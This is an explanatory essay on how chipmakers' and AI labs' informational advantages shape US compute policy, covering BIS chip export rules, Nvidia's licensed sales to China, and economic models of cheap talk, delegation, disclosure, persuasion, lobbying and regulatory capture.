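# How the informational advantages of chipmakers and AI labs shape compute policy

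## What regulators of AI chips and computing power need to know, and who knows it

Compute policy consists of government rules on AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Many of these rules depend on facts that the regulated companies know and officials do not. One such fact is whether selling chips to China makes American customers wait longer for theirs. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has sold some of them to China under US licences. In January 2026 the US government made it a condition for licensing certain chips that the sales not cause such delays, and it relies on the exporter to certify this.

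An official who wanted to check whether chip sales to China delay other customers' orders would need Nvidia's order book, its promised delivery dates, and its contracts for factory time and memory chips. Public statements help only a little. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter and had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that she also said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue. Chips for China may have been taking factory time that the customers in that backlog were waiting for. Or the H200, the older chip that Nvidia sold to China, may be made on different production lines,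 so that stopping it does not speed up other orders. The backlog fits either explanation, and only Nvidia and its suppliers can tell which is right.

An informational advantage is a firm's knowledge of facts that matter to a rule and that the regulator cannot easily observe. A firm can have this advantage without using it to influence the rule, and what it tells the regulator can be true even when it serves the firm's interests.

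### The instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls, the most developed part of compute policy. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China. Under the first rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the exporter could justify the sale. It now identifies the chips it controls mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements.

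Some exceptions depend on how the exporter describes its product. BIS lets firms ship certain chips to some destinations, but not to China, without a licence or notice if the chips are not designed or marketed for data centres. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this exception in its December 2024 review, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

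A training-compute threshold applies to AI developers rather than chip sellers. It is a number of operations above which a model's developer takes on legal duties, such as testing the model or notifying a regulator. The developer counts the operations used in training. The European Union and California both have such thresholds.

Reporting duties require a firm to give the government data, often in exchange for a lighter rule. BIS's newest chip rule, issued in November 2026, requires licences for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files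 reports. Data centres outside China will have to certify that they serve no Chinese customers, according to Technopolis News. In this kind of self-certification, a firm formally tells the government that it meets a condition, using data it supplies itself.

### Who holds the facts

| Fact a rule depends on | Who holds it | What the government can observe itself | What outsiders can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
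| Chip performance | The designer, long before launch | Published specifications; its own tests of chips on sale | Speed, from benchmarks after launch |
| Units sold | The designer, distributors and server makers | Licence applications; records of shipments leaving the US | Revenue by region, while the firm publishes it |
| Order backlog | The designer and its largest customers | Almost nothing, unless it demands the order book | Whatever executives tell investors |
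| Final location | The last reseller and the data-centre operator | Spot checks on declared users | Wide ranges, from court cases and trade data |
| Foreign rivals' output | The rival and its factories | Intelligence; examination of the rival's chips | Wide ranges, from teardowns and factory capacity |
| Computation used in training | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | Little beyond what the developer reports | Rough totals, from hardware and training time or from model and data size |

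Speed is the easiest of these facts to check, because anyone with a laboratory and a chip can measure it. But the designer knows more about future chips, including what it will launch next and how far it can alter a design to get under a limit.

BIS can also see licensed sales. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. BIS knows less about goods once they are abroad. Matt Borman, a senior BIS official until early 2025, said in 2025 that the bureau still lacked complete information on shipments leaving other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. BIS also can't tell from licences what was shipped, because exporters use only about half of those it approves.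 Company accounts once provided some of the missing information. Technopolis News noted that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported $104 billion of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia stopped breaking out the figure.

BIS relies on visits to check where chips end up. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, covering every kind of controlled good, and processed 37,943 licence applications that year. BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

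Foreign rivals' chip output is an exception, because American chipmakers do not know it either. They know more than most, since they compete for customers with Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. But an exporter seeking permission to sell gains from a high estimate of Huawei's output, because a ban on American sales achieves less if Huawei can make more chips.

### How BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip rules

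BIS officials told GAO that work on the first chip rule began in spring 2022. BIS started from public comments it had collected in 2018 on emerging technologies and information the National Security Council had supplied in January 2022. Energy Department experts in advanced semiconductors gave technical help. To limit disruption to the market, BIS consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from both industry and government. It also talked to experts at companies and federal agencies about where to set the technical specifications. Six other departments reviewed the drafts.

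BIS issued the October 2022 rule, and the two that revised it in October 2023, as interim final rules, which take effect before the public comment period ends. Its main stated reason was that taking comments first would have given buyers time to stockpile.

Companies complained that BIS had consulted too little before the first rule, and that the text was so complex that two engineers could read one passage in opposite ways. GAO drew these complaints from BIS's summary of 145 public comments and from interviews with four chip companies, one outside lawyer and two trade associations. The complaints are weak evidence of how much influence the industry had, since a company that got most of what it wanted still has reason to ask for the rest.

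After BIS published the limits, some firms redesigned their chips to perform slightly below them, so that they needed no licence. BIS and a trade association both confirmed this to GAO. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, partly to catch those chips. In that first round, then, firms used their technical knowledge to design around the published rule. The public record contains far less about any effect that knowledge had on the drafting.

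### Rules without notice and comment

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and anyone it harms can ask a court to review it. Export controls are largely exempt from both requirements. The current exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, comes from a 2018 export-control law. The previous law had the same exemption, but in it Congress also stated its intent that, where practicable, export rules be published in proposed form with a meaningful opportunity for comment (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). The 2018 section on procedure omits that statement and instead requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance. A separate section does require a comment period for controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies.

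BIS may still ask for comments, and did so for each of the three chip rules, so part of the record is public. The earlier part is mostly missing. GAO found that BIS talked to companies about the technical limits, but its account does not identify the companies or describe their advice. Because the chip rules have no proposed text, someone studying influence on them cannot compare it with the final text, as they could for an ordinary rule. The nearest substitute is to compare the 2022 rule with its 2023 revision.

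The November 2026 rule followed the same path and took effect on the day of publication. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company that wanted to shape the rule would have done better to call those offices than BIS, whose files might contain little record of the conversation.

### Staff and data at BIS

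An agency with enough engineers can check some of what firms tell it. From 2013 to 2024, BIS's budget roughly doubled and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But Export Administration, the unit that reviews licences and writes rules, went from 217 positions to 218, while the number of licence applications BIS processed grew 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. GAO also found that BIS had made no bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and kept licensing information in several classified and unclassified systems. Energy Department officials, who review applications, said they do not always know when a background report on a foreign buyer exists.

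BIS's head count has since fallen by 101, or 19 percent, from its 2024 level, according to federal personnel data in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg story carried by TTNews. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, by some accounts, at least 15 licensing officers. Congress raised the 2026 budget by 23 percent, though most of the new money was for enforcement posts. Parts of the story rest on anonymous sources, and a person familiar with the bureau disputed some of it, blaming slower licensing on a government shutdown and a fall in applications. BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. Borman said pay is a persistent problem because the people BIS needs can earn more in the industry it regulates.

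The best public figure on how quickly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processes chip export licences came from the industry it regulates. Licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which compiled the figure from its members. That was about double the 38-day average for all licences in fiscal 2023. BIS had not yet published its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. The 76-day figure may well be accurate, but the firms that supplied the data wanted faster licensing.

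### Capture and information capture

Capture occurs when a regulator consistently serves the regulated industry's interest over the public's because of the industry's own efforts. The industry's role as the cause is the most important part of this definition. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts were strong enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift.

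So a rule that suits the industry does not by itself prove capture. The match may be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter adds that it may reflect ordinary representation of interests, and concludes that the field's standards of evidence have been rather low. For example, scholars and senators have long quoted an 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come round to the railways' view, but this was only a prediction by someone with a stake in the matter.

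If BIS loosens a limit and Nvidia's sales rise, either capture or a sincere judgement that Chinese laboratories would otherwise buy from Huawei could explain the decision. Telling the two apart requires knowing why BIS believed what it did about Huawei, and who told it.

Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, also used data on 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups that fail to get their way are more likely to call the regulatory process captured. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but leaves the public better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced.

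Information capture is regulatory capture that works through the supply, volume or technical complexity of information. The term comes from Wagner's (2010) *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a study of pollution rules that used it more narrowly. Wagner described agencies that must by law consider everything anyone sends them. Well-funded parties send a great deal, other groups can no longer afford to keep up, and the outcome comes to favor those who remain. This can happen without anyone planning it, even when officials are determined to resist. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, insist that capture requires intent.

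This fits the chip rules only in part. The legal mechanism is mostly absent, because the exemption frees BIS from the duty to consider every comment and from most lawsuits over how it answered them. Other conditions are strongly present: the subject is highly technical, the expert staff is small, and groups without their own chip engineers can contribute little on where to set a performance limit. Under the chip rules, a company would have more reason to become the one BIS calls with questions than to flood it with documents.

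### Why BIS asks the industry anyway

An agency that refused to hear from companies would write worse rules. After the 2022 rule, commenters told BIS that its reach was too broad and its performance calculations too complicated. BIS simplified the calculations and clarified that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. It could confirm both problems by rereading its own rule, without relying on the industry's factual claims. Companies also see effects that laboratory tests can't show. One company with a plant in China said it struggled to make sure its suppliers understood what they could still export. Borman, after more than two decades at BIS, thought that imposing a control was fairly easy but foreseeing its consequences was much harder.

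Relying on a firm's information is a concern when the firm gains from one answer and nobody else can check it. Testing a chip would expose a false figure for its speed, but BIS could write a rule based on a chipmaker's slanted account of its order backlog, or of how many chips Huawei will make next year, before anyone discovered the problem.

Consultation has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Drafting takes time, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the process may signal to firms that controls are coming, which gives Chinese buyers a chance to stockpile. A company that BIS consults about where to set a limit also learns roughly where the limit will be.

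## Formal models of what a regulator can learn from an interested firm

Economists have built mathematical models of a decision-maker who depends on someone who is better informed and has a stake in the outcome. The simplest have one firm and one honest official who has time to think. Others make the official bribable or overworked, or include several rival informants. Even in the simplest models, what the official learns depends heavily on whether the firm can prove its claims, who designs the test, and what the firm must give up to communicate.

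One example illustrates most of these models. A regulator must set a performance limit for chips sold to China, on a scale from 0, the tightest, to 1, the loosest. The loosest safe limit, s, lies somewhere on this scale. The firm knows s, but the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. A limit above s lets dangerous chips through and a limit below s blocks harmless sales, so the regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the limit and s. The firm's loss is the square of the distance between the limit and s + b, where b, the firm's bias, is how much looser than s it wants the limit to be. With no information from the firm, the regulator does best to choose 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

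### Claims that nobody can check

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the two sides want different things. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later repaired part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

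If the firm wants a limit 0.05 above the safe one (b = 0.05) and the regulator believed any number it gave, the firm would report its true figure plus 0.05. A regulator who knew this would subtract 0.05, the firm would then add 0.10, and so on, so no exact figure is credible. The firm can credibly say only that the safe limit lies in some range, and the regulator then sets the limit at the middle of that range.

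The ranges must be set so that the firm never gains by naming the wrong one. At the boundary between two ranges, the firm must like the two resulting limits equally, so its favourite, 0.05 above the boundary, must lie halfway between them. Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the scale, to leave room for the shortest range. The number of distinct credible messages is the largest N that meets this condition. The extra lengths total 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the firm has three messages. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three ranges puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467.

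| Where the firm says the safe limit lies | Width of the range | Limit the regulator sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

Suppose the true figure is 0.40 and the firm wants a limit of 0.45. If it reports the middle range, the regulator sets the limit at 0.30, which is 0.15 tighter than the firm wants. Reporting the top range would produce a limit of 0.733, which is 0.28 looser than it wants, so the firm truthfully reports the middle range. Such reports reduce the regulator's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.016. The firm also gains, because its expected loss is always the regulator's plus b², where b is the gap between the limits they want (0.05 here).

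The claim most favourable to the firm, that the safe limit is high, is also the vaguest. The claim that the limit is below 0.133 is precise, and the regulator can accept it because a firm that wants loose limits has little reason to make it falsely. This pattern depends on the firm already having its information. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) lets the informed party choose what to learn, at a cost, before speaking, and finds that the claims in its favour can then be the more precise ones.

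As the bias grows, the firm can credibly send fewer distinct messages. At b = 0.2 it has two, with the cut at 0.1, so it can convey only whether the safe limit lies in the bottom tenth of the scale. At b = 0.25 the lower range shrinks to nothing, and the regulator should ignore the firm's messages.

If officials and chipmakers behaved this way, company submissions would be specific where they concede something and broad where they argue for looser rules. The firm's advice would also leave the average limit unchanged, at 0.5 in the example, because a regulator who allows for the bias is right on average. A chip rule that was too loose because officials took a company's word would be evidence against the model, particularly its assumption that officials know b.

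For chip policy, though, the model's weakest assumption is that the firm's preferred limit rises and falls with the safe limit, s, and that the firm would dislike a limit far above s. A chipmaker may simply want to sell as much as it can. One reason it might still care about s is that dangerous sales provoke tighter rules, as in 2023, when BIS extended its controls to chips that firms had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits. If that threat is weak, the firm will make the same claims whatever the value of s, so the regulator learns nothing from them without supporting evidence.

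### Letting the firm decide

The regulator could instead let the firm set the limit. With b = 0.05, the firm would choose s + 0.05, and the regulator's loss would be b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of its loss when it relies on the firm's advice. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that delegating a decision beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, delegation beats asking for advice at every bias small enough for the advice to convey any information. The regulator does better deciding alone only when b² exceeds 1/12, that is, when the bias is above about 0.29.

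A regulator who copied the firm's number into the rule would get the same result, though to outsiders this would look much like capture. The regulator has to accept a slightly loose rule to use what the firm knows, but the public would still be better off than under any limit the regulator could have set alone. This works only if the regulator does not correct the number afterwards. Once the firm expects the regulator to subtract 0.05, it stops giving exact figures and returns to the three vague messages. Self-certification is one way for a government to commit to leaving the number alone, since the sale goes ahead on the firm's statement. That is one legitimate reason to accept it when the two sides want nearly the same thing.

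In between, the regulator can let the firm choose any limit up to a ceiling, which in this example is best set at 1 − b, or it can put an official in charge whose views lie between the public's and the firm's. Dessein identified cases in which such an intermediary is the best choice. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran 2025), a review of the field, describes newer, related work in which agencies become partly "captured" because they have to move closer to the industry's preferences to get information from it. The table gives the regulator's expected loss under each arrangement, assuming the official's views are exactly halfway between the public's and the firm's.

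| Who decides, and how | b = 0.05 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator, alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The regulator, after hearing the firm | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| An official halfway between them, after hearing the firm | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| The firm, freely | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| The firm, up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 0.054 |

The halfway official does better than an unbiased one in every column. Appointing a head of licensing with some sympathy for the industry is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself, because a government concerned only with the public might have picked the same person. The ceiling makes the most difference at the two larger biases because it blocks the firm's most harmful choices.

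Under licensing, the firm proposes a sale and the agency can veto it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than giving it up, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A firm that expects a veto proposes what it thinks will pass, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows. This can be an argument for licences if chipmakers' interests in China are far from the government's, or for a clear limit with no case-by-case review below it if they are closer.

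Delegating a decision to a firm looks worse when the firm also chooses what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses how much to learn about its own best action and how much about the decision-maker's. An expert with full control over the decision studies only its own. An expert who has to persuade the decision-maker knows that advice based on such one-sided research will be discounted, and under some conditions it therefore gathers information equally useful to both. The decision-maker then does better by asking for advice than by delegating. A chipmaker free to certify its own sales has much more reason to study demand in China than to study what the buyers do with the chips.

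If this reasoning guided chip policy, BIS would accept a firm's word where their interests are close and make the decision itself where they are not. The November 2026 rule partly fits that pattern, since exporters to the five listed countries can file reports instead of seeking licences when the buyer has American headquarters. The January 2026 condition that sales to China must not delay American orders is harder to classify. Nvidia has commercial reasons not to keep its largest American customers waiting, which brings its interests closer to the regulator's and makes b smaller, but a big Chinese order at a good price makes b larger.

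The case for delegation depends on b, the firm's bias, which nobody outside the company can measure. Some agencies also delegate because they have no choice. Groll and O'Halloran point out that agencies short of expertise or resources tend in practice to "re-delegate" rule-making to the industry. These agencies delegate without comparing the firm's bias with their own lack of information.

### Proof, and what silence means

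Chipmakers can document some of their claims with evidence such as laboratory reports, order books or shipping records. A separate line of work concerns this kind of verifiable disclosure, in which the firm may withhold information but cannot falsify it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) traces that work to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose the firm holds a report that establishes s and, to make the case harder, wants the loosest limit it can get, whatever the truth. It can publish the report or keep quiet. If the regulator treated silence as uninformative and set the limit at 0.5, every firm whose report showed more than 0.5 would publish. Only firms below 0.5 would stay silent, and their average is 0.25, so the regulator should set the limit for silent firms at 0.25. Every firm above 0.25 would then publish, which lowers the average of those still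 silent to 0.125. The process continues until only a firm with the worst possible report has nothing to gain by publishing.

The regulator should treat silence as a sign of the worst possible report. Firms expect this, so they disclose. The regulator learns s exactly and loses nothing, even though this firm's bias is more extreme than the one that made cheap talk worthless. The regulator needs only to be sceptical and to know that the firm has the report, so no law has to compel disclosure.

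In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that a firm can keep bad results hidden when the regulator does not know whether it has data. Suppose there is one chance in four that the firm has no data, and it has no way to prove this. The regulator then cannot treat silence as the worst news, because some silent firms have nothing to report. The process stops at 1/3, so firms with reports above 1/3 publish, firms with reports below it stay silent, and the regulator sets a limit of 1/3 for silent firms. Half of all firms stay silent, and half of those are withholding a report. If there is only one chance in a hundred that the firm has no data, the lowest 9 percent of reports still stay hidden.

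Publication that hurts the firm for other reasons has a similar effect. Suppose that showing the regulator the report also reveals it to competitors, and that this hurts the firm as much as a limit tighter by 0.1. Then every firm with a figure below 0.2 stays silent, and the regulator, reasoning correctly, sets a limit of 0.1 for silent firms.

Nvidia's decision to stop breaking out its Singapore revenue shows how hard the 1981 argument is to apply. The company certainly has the figure, so it cannot use Dye's excuse of not having the information. An official following the argument would conclude that the figure had become awkward for Nvidia. But Nvidia may equally have wanted to keep it from rivals and customers, or have dropped it as no longer useful once readers mistook the place of billing for the place of delivery. The official can still ask for the figure in confidence. Nvidia could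 then no longer cite rivals as a reason to withhold it, so a refusal would be stronger evidence that the figure is awkward.

Under this theory, a regulator should expect firms to volunteer good news, with documents, and to leave gaps where the news is bad. The theory works best for facts that a firm needs to do business, such as its order backlog. It works poorly for the final location of chips, because a designer that sells through distributors can truthfully say that it does not know where a given chip is. Dye's model treats ignorance as a matter of luck, but a firm that benefits from ignorance can choose it, for example by not asking its distributors for resale records.

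Many statements to a regulator fall between proof and talk that carries no penalty for lying. In Kartik's model, the sender can lie, but the penalty grows the further the claim is from the truth. A signed certificate fits this model better than either extreme, since a firm that lies to a federal agency risks prosecution. How much the regulator can learn from the certificate then depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of the firm being caught.

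### Choosing the test

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, and the firm's advantage is that it chooses how to look for it. Suppose a firm applies for a licence to sell a chip above the limit. The official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the sale is harmless and will approve it if that probability reaches 0.5. The firm pays for a study, chooses its design, and must report the result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor and a judge, and its answer applies directly here.

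Out of 100 such applications, 30 are harmless and 70 harmful. A perfect test would pass only the 30 harmless ones. The test that best serves the firm passes those 30 and also 3/7 of the harmful ones, which is another 30. Half of the passes are then harmful, so an official who sees a pass puts the chance of harmlessness at exactly 0.5, just enough to approve. The official therefore approves 60 applications, twice as many as are harmless, despite reasoning correctly and knowing that the firm designed the test to win approvals.

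In practice, a test like this might measure a single chip's speed. Every harmless chip would pass, but so would some chips that are dangerous when a buyer connects thousands of them.

If blocking a harmless sale and allowing a harmful one count as equally bad mistakes, the official does as well with the firm's test as with no study at all. Refusing everything would block the 30 harmless sales, and approving on the firm's test lets through 30 harmful ones. The firm gets all the gain from the new information.

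The official can recover some of it by being harder to convince. If approval requires a 0.75 probability that a sale is harmless, the firm must design a better test that passes the 30 harmless sales and only 10 harmful ones. Approvals fall to 40, a quarter of them wrong, and total mistakes drop from 30 to 10. A bar of 0.75 is right for an official who thinks approving a harmful sale is three times as bad as refusing a harmless one. An official who thinks the two equally bad would also gain by announcing that bar, but would be tempted to drop it when a study raised the probability only to 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an official who can fully commit to a rule can force the firm to run a fully revealing test by promising to refuse whenever any doubt remains.

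The result changes when the decision is a number. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbying group that commissions a study to sway a politician's choice of policy on a scale. If the group's favourite policy moves closely enough with the truth, the study that suits it best reveals everything, however far its favourite is from the public's. This applies to the chipmaker with a constant bias. At b = 0.25 the regulator learns nothing from its unsupported claims, yet the chipmaker would pay for an honest study of the safe limit and publish it, because errors in either direction hurt it too. A group whose favourite barely moves with the truth commissions no study.

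The group does not pay for a slanted study in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that this is hard to reconcile with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest the mismatch may arise because the audience is not fully rational, because funders can distort results afterwards, or because real payoffs differ from those in the example.

For a yes-or-no licence, several signs would suggest that a firm is choosing tests this way. Its tests would pass some harmful sales but never fail a harmless one, so a failed test would be conclusive evidence of harm. Approvals would also cluster just above the official's standard. A regulator could check for one-sided errors by rerunning the company's test on chips whose risks the regulator already understands.

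The weakest assumption for chip policy is that the firm publicly commits to a test and reports whatever the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give medical trials as a case where this roughly holds, because researchers must register the design before enrolling anyone. Chipmakers have no such registry, so a company can run five analyses of Huawei's output and send BIS the one it likes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* treats a related problem, in which the reporting body is honest with some probability and otherwise releases whatever the interested party wants. In the licence example, if there is a 20 percent chance that officials are reading a doctored report, the firm needs a stricter test, one that passes 2/7 of harmful sales instead of 3/7, to win the same 60 approvals. Once the chance of doctoring passes 3/7, no report persuades the official and approvals fall to zero, so the firm itself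 would want an independent laboratory.

Firms may also misjudge what officials already believe. If the official's starting belief is 0.25, perhaps because of intelligence the firm has not seen, a pass on the test above raises it only to 0.44 and the official refuses every application. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a persuader who does not know the listener's starting belief. Secrecy about what BIS knows has some value because a firm unsure of the official's belief has to leave a margin for error.

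Officials also care how their decisions make them look. In *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li 2024), a politician wants to seem competent, and the public knows that a capable politician sometimes goes against the lobbyist. When everyone knows what the lobbyist wants, refusing makes the politician look better, so the lobbyist has to supply a more informative test to win approval. When the lobbyist's aims are unknown, the politician's concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, and a less informative test may be enough. Under this model, BIS benefits from the public knowing that Nvidia wants to sell in China. It is harder to tell what a trade association wants when its members include both chipmakers and their customers.

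### Spending money to be heard

Spending on lobbying can be informative even when the message has no content. In the standard model, published by Jan Potters and Frans van Winden in 1992, an interest group knows whether its case is good, but the official sees only whether it lobbies.

In the licence example, suppose that approval is worth 10 to the firm if the sale is harmless but only 4 if it is harmful, because a harmful sale brings penalties and tighter rules later. If lobbying costs 6, only firms with harmless sales lobby, and the official can approve every firm that does. If it costs 12, nobody lobbies and the official learns nothing. If it costs 2, both kinds of firm would lobby if that guaranteed approval, so the official cannot approve every firm that lobbies. In the stable outcome, all 30 firms with harmless sales lobby, along with 30 of the 70 others, and the official approves half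 of the firms that lobby. The official makes 30 mistakes per 100 firms, as many as by refusing everyone.

Lobbying can therefore inform the official only when its cost is in the middle range, and even then more than one outcome is possible. Potters and van Winden found that when the official already leans toward the group's preferred policy, lobbying either separates good cases from bad ones or gives the official no information. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that a third outcome exists, in which lobbying is a partial signal because one kind of group lobbies only some of the time.

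On this account, a sudden, expensive campaign should make an official take the claim more seriously, and a cheap form letter should not. Neither inference is reliable for chip sales. A lobbying campaign in Washington costs a tiny fraction of what Nvidia has earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter, so the spending is weak evidence of whether the case is good. The model also works only if the firm gains more from a harmless sale than from a harmful one. A buyer pays the same price for a chip whatever it plans to do with it, so only the fear of later punishment creates a difference, and that fear depends on enforcement.

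Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, adds the option for the official to pay to check the lobbyist's claim. A lobbyist caught lying loses only what he spent on lobbying. If lobbyists always told the truth, the official would never check, and lobbyists would then gain by lying. So in equilibrium lobbyists sometimes lie and the official sometimes checks.

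Suppose a check costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision, and lobbying costs a tenth of what approval is worth. Of 100 applications, the firm lobbies for all 30 harmless sales and bluffs on about 7.5 of the 70 harmful ones. The official checks 90 percent of the claims, and fewer than one harmful sale gets through. If checking becomes twice as expensive, the official still checks 90 percent, but bluffs rise to 20 and harmful approvals to 2. If checking stays at its original cost but lobbying costs 40 percent of what approval is worth, bluffs stay at 7.5, but the official checks only 60 percent of claims and harmful approvals rise to 3.

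The public does not always share the benefit. Lobbying helps everyone if the official would otherwise have decided in ignorance. But if the official would otherwise have investigated every case, lobbying leads them to do less work and let a few harmful sales through. This leaves the official better off and the public worse off, even if the official takes no bribe and acts in good faith. A comment published under the same title, *Lobbying when the Decisionmaker can acquire independent information* (1997), argued that Rasmusen had overlooked a plausible equilibrium and that lobbying does not always fully replace the official's own inquiries.

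Rasmusen's model implies that an agency that checks claims should expect to keep finding false ones. In the example, one lobbied claim in five is false, which equals the cost of a check divided by the cost of a mistake. An agency that never catches a firm in a false claim may not be checking much. The model also assumes that a check always uncovers the truth. This is optimistic for exports, where an inspector who finds the declared number of servers in a warehouse learns only that they were there that day.

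## Formal models of capture and of rival informants

In the models of advice and persuasion, officials mostly want a good rule and lack only the facts. In models of capture, the official often has the facts, or could get them, and still writes the rule the firm wants. Such an official may hide a finding in return for favours or back down to avoid a fight. An official may also rely on the industry for staff work or expertise. Economists have separately modelled what happens when a second interested party can answer the firm's claims.

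### Buying an official's silence

The standard model of a hidden finding is Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), which became a journal article in 1991. A legislature pays a firm to supply something. The firm's costs may be naturally low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one collects the higher payment and can put less effort into saving money. The legislature therefore employs an agency to investigate. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found none.

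The firm will reward the agency for staying silent only when the agency has found that the firm's costs are low, since a high-cost firm has no profitable secret to protect. Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list more common favours, such as a future job, personal friendship, holding back public criticism of the agency, and contributions to politicians who influence it.

Suppose the secret is worth 100 to the firm, and the firm must spend 2 to give the official a benefit of 1, because favours carry legal risk and the official would rather have the money than the dinners. The firm will spend at most 100, so the official can gain at most 50. If an honest report brings the official at least 50 more than a report of finding nothing, the firm cannot offer the official more for staying silent. In general, to prevent a deal, the extra reward for reporting, multiplied by what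 the firm must spend per unit of benefit to the official, must be at least as large as the secret's value to the firm.

In this model, the reward is worth paying. Laffont and Tirole put the waste from raising tax money in the United States at about 30 cents per dollar. Paying the official 50 therefore wastes 15, while leaving the firm with 100 of public money wastes 30. In export control, the loss from a hidden finding would come from a dangerous sale rather than wasted tax money, and would possibly be much larger.

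The legislature can also write rules that make the secret worth less. In the model, it pays a high-cost firm an amount closer to its actual costs, with a smaller bonus for economising, so a low-cost firm gains less by posing as one. If the stake falls from 100 to 60, a reward of 30 is enough. But a high-cost firm then has less reason to reduce its costs.

A chip rule could lower the stake in a similar way. Suppose a BIS engineer finds that a chip just under the performance limit can run faster than its maker stated. With a sharp limit, that finding decides whether the firm can sell the chip in China. If the burden on the exporter rose gradually with speed, the firm would lose much less from the same finding and gain less by hiding it. A complete ban goes further, since no finding about a particular chip could change the outcome, but it also blocks every harmless sale. In Laffont and Tirole's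 model, the equivalent of a ban is to do without high-cost firms, which becomes more attractive as interest groups gain influence over the agency.

In the basic model, nobody does the agency a favour, because the legislature anticipates the deal and prevents it. An outsider would see blunt rules and an agency with little discretion. So even if BIS had a clean record, the threat of capture could still have affected its rules. But blunt rules are poor evidence of that threat, since a shortage of staff or a fear of stockpiling could produce them too.

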